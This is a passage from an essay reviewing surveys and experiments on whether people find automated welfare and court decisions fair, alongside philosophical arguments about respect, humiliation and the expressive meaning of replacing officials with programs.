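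The researchers found no evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed another benefit in the past, knew a claimant or expected to become one. This result should discourage anyone who hopes that the prospect of claiming benefits will help officials see a case as the claimant does. However, role-reversibility, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend it, does not require decision-makers to be good at guessing what other people want.

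This also matters for governments that consult the public, because most of the people who reply will not be claimants, and those who sincerely try to speak for claimants may overstate claimants' support for automation. The researchers collected the answers for the first two studies in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so both groups' opinions may have changed since.

### Hearings, reasons and signatures

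Experiments with the general public help explain why people prefer a human decision-maker. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, told 1,710 Americans about a man who is refused a refund, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a scale from 1 to 7.

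In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap between the fairness ratings of the human judge and the algorithm was 0.58. A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 and understandable reasoning by 0.30, which together about equal the gap. At the algorithm's hearing, the defendant, John, spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants did not consider this pointless, and it raised the algorithm's rating about as much as an ordinary hearing raised the human judge's.

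Chen and colleagues conclude that better procedures can offset the disadvantage of having no human judge. But they reach this conclusion by comparing a good automated procedure with a poor human one. When John got a hearing and clear reasoning from both, people still rated the human higher. Chen and colleagues estimate that doubts about the algorithm's accuracy explain 29 per cent of this remaining gap, and doubts about its thoroughness another 27 per cent. The belief that it did not understand John's perspective explains 12 per cent, and his lack of a voice only 2 per cent. This gives only limited support to Susienka, who might see the gap as a sign that people value recognition. The estimates rest on assumptions that nobody can verify and leave part of the gap unexplained, but they suggest that people want a human judge largely because they expect better decisions.

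Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied decisions closer to welfare. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters refusing a refugee's request to move nearer his sister, a mother's request for a daycare place and a student's application to a master's programme. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letters gave no reasons or only general ones, people rated the official's decisions about half a point fairer than the automated ones on a seven-point scale. When the letters gave reasons specific to the case, such as that none of the mother's chosen daycare centres had a free place, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points.

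The estimates also imply that people rated an automated decision with specific reasons about 0.6 points fairer than an official's decision with no reasons. An agency that wants its refusals to seem fair should therefore improve its explanations before it worries about whether an official or a machine makes the decision. But participants were reading about disappointing decisions that affected other people, and someone who has just lost their income might care more about who made the decision.

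In the more recent *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 people about court decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the human reviewer eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. This should worry anyone who judges a system by how fair it seems. The researchers warn that it invites "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system seem legitimate. Green raised the same concern about policies that promise human oversight.

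The reviewer fully reassured White and conservative participants but only partly reassured Black liberals. McCorduck thought that people who had experienced prejudice from human judges might reasonably prefer a computer. The Black liberals may well distrust human judges, but they still seem to have considered a purely human decision fairer than one involving an algorithm.

### Preferences that depend on the question

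*On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports surveys in six countries in which a strong majority wanted humans to make decisions in ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks. Briefly describing the data behind the algorithm cut that majority by 11 percentage points. A preference that shifts this much after a couple of sentences is weak evidence of a deep moral objection to machines.

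*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found the opposite preference in an online experiment, where more than 60 per cent of participants chose an algorithm over a person to decide how to redistribute money. Fear of human bias did not explain the choice. Yet participants were happier with the decisions that people made, according to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* This is a problem for Susienka's suggestion that people who prefer a machine should be able to choose one, because a claimant might choose the program and then be less happy with its decision than she would have been with an official's.

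### What people find degrading

Ratings do not show what people mean when they call a decision unfair. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about automated decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. None of the cases concerned welfare, and every decision went against the person involved. Some participants found the use of a machine impersonal in itself. One complained that there was "no sense of negotiation".

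The participant quoted in the paper's title objected that the decision relied on statistics about other people and ignored the man's actual ability. Orwat points out that an official can make the same mistake. Participants were more comfortable with explanations that told people what they could change, such as how much extra income would have secured a loan.

One participant found it hard to say whether a computer's decision was fair, because a computer only does what somebody has told it to do. A claimant who resents a refusal may have the same difficulty, especially if she does not know who wrote the program's rules.

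Binns and colleagues did not test human decisions, so their participants might have made many of the same complaints about a bank manager. They also ran two online studies, with 325 and 65 people. Researchers who study fairness at work usually ask whether decision-makers treated people with dignity and respect. People found such questions hard to interpret, partly because the questions seemed to assume a human decision-maker, so Binns and colleagues left them out. That was sensible, but it means their ratings measure whether decisions seemed fair and understandable, not whether they seemed respectful.

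### Telling a machine instead of a person

Some people find it easier to confide in a machine. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew that it was only a program, yet after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. Lucas and colleagues tested this kind of reaction in *It's Only a Computer* (2014). An animated character interviewed participants about their health, and the researchers told some of them that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, tried less hard to make a good impression and showed more sadness.

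Nobody in that experiment risked losing money by being honest. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Americans who had been refused food stamps at least once. Some said hostile or suspicious caseworkers had made them feel like criminals, and even neutral caseworkers could leave applicants feeling guilty for asking. The interviewees tried a language-model assistant that answered questions about the programme's rules. They expected people to share more with such a system because they would feel "watched less".

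The ten participants were recruited from an online forum, and nine had university or professional degrees, so they cannot represent the 41 million Americans who receive food stamps. None had made a real claim through the assistant, so they were describing what they expected. The assistant also only gave advice, and they might have been more guarded with a program that could refuse their claims.

Claimants can also be wrong to feel unobserved. A woman who tells a chatbot that her boyfriend stays four nights a week may feel relieved that no one reacted. If the agency keeps a transcript and uses it to decide that the two are a couple, she has revealed more than she would have told a caseworker, and to more people. An agency that wants to spare claimants embarrassment should tell them, before they type anything, who can read their answers and whether those answers can affect their benefits.

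Jo and colleagues report that supportive caseworkers also encouraged applicants to be open. Claimants who prefer a machine may mainly want to avoid being judged. A kind official could spare them that too, but claimants cannot choose their official.

### When nobody answers

Claimants may accept a program's decision and still want to talk to somebody about it. *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, a 2025 article by KFF Health News, describes John McGing's call to the US Social Security Administration on behalf of his son. He wanted to know how to avoid an overpayment that the government might later reclaim. An automated agent kept giving him stock replies to questions he had not asked, until it put him through to a person. McGing had worked for the agency, so he at least knew what to ask for. Former officials said that the agency had tested the tool under the previous administration but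 had not introduced it.

One bad call does not show how often this happens. Many people ring only to find out when their money will arrive, and an immediate automated answer serves them better than an hour on hold. But someone with an unusual problem can be worse off using a program than waiting in a queue that eventually leads to a person. An agency could avoid this by letting callers reach an official whenever they ask and publishing how long that takes.

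Losing this contact is different from losing a human decision-maker. Robodebt's designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the scheme's letters, which would have hurt recipients even if an official had calculated every debt. A program could refuse the woman from the warehouse, and an official could still ring her that afternoon to explain why and ask how she will manage. Susienka would say that nobody had borne the weight of the decision, but the woman would have had someone's attention, which may be much of what people miss when they complain about machines.

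### What hurt feelings can prove

A person can be disrespected without feeling it. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill describes the Self-Deprecator, a man who thinks so little of himself that he does not object when others take advantage of him. If a benefits office treated such a man badly by ignoring him, he might still say in a survey that he was satisfied, because he had expected nothing better. Surveys could therefore overstate how well claimants are treated if those claimants have low expectations.

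People can also feel insulted by fair treatment. A retired bank manager might find it humiliating to prove his identity like everyone else, but the agency doesn't wrong him by refusing to make an exception. By Margalit's test, he has no sound reason to feel humiliated.

Recipients' feelings may still be evidence of a wrong in another way, because how people understand an act helps determine what it expresses. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman compares seating pupils by surname with making Black passengers sit at the back of the bus. Only the second rule demeans people, because history and convention have given it that meaning. On her view, an act can demean people regardless of the intention behind it or whether they feel demeaned.

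Suppose a tax office gives every millionaire a named official to call, while the benefits office gives claimants only a program. In a society where personal attention is a sign of importance, claimants could reasonably take this to mean that they are not worth anyone's time, although neither office intends an insult. Surveys can help show whether people see it that way. If they do, the state has a reason to change the arrangement even if every decision is correct.

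The main objection to letting public understanding determine what an act means is that public understanding can be prejudiced. Some white customers in a segregated town might have felt insulted when a Black clerk served them, but the clerk would have done nothing disrespectful, even if most of the town agreed with them. Public understanding is also easy to manipulate. If meaning depended only on what people thought, an agency could make its refusals respectful by running an advertising campaign or by hiring someone to approve them without reading them.

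One reply comes from Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, who argue in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000) that the meaning of an act is what a community would recognise in it after examining its own practices critically, which may differ from what its members think now. This deals with the cases of the prejudiced town and the advertising campaign. But it also makes surveys less decisive, because someone has to judge which reactions would survive that examination, and the surveys were supposed to help answer much the same question.

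The argument supports Susienka less than it first appears to, because an insult that depends on public understanding could fade as people get used to automated refusals, while her complaint would still apply.

Researchers could do more to separate these complaints. They could show claimants the same correct, well-explained refusal, and vary whether a program or an official made it and whether richer people get an official for similar decisions. They could then ask claimants whether the arrangement seems fair and what it implies about them. If claimants objected only when richer people got an official, the insult would be the unequal treatment, and a government could remove it by using the same program for everyone.
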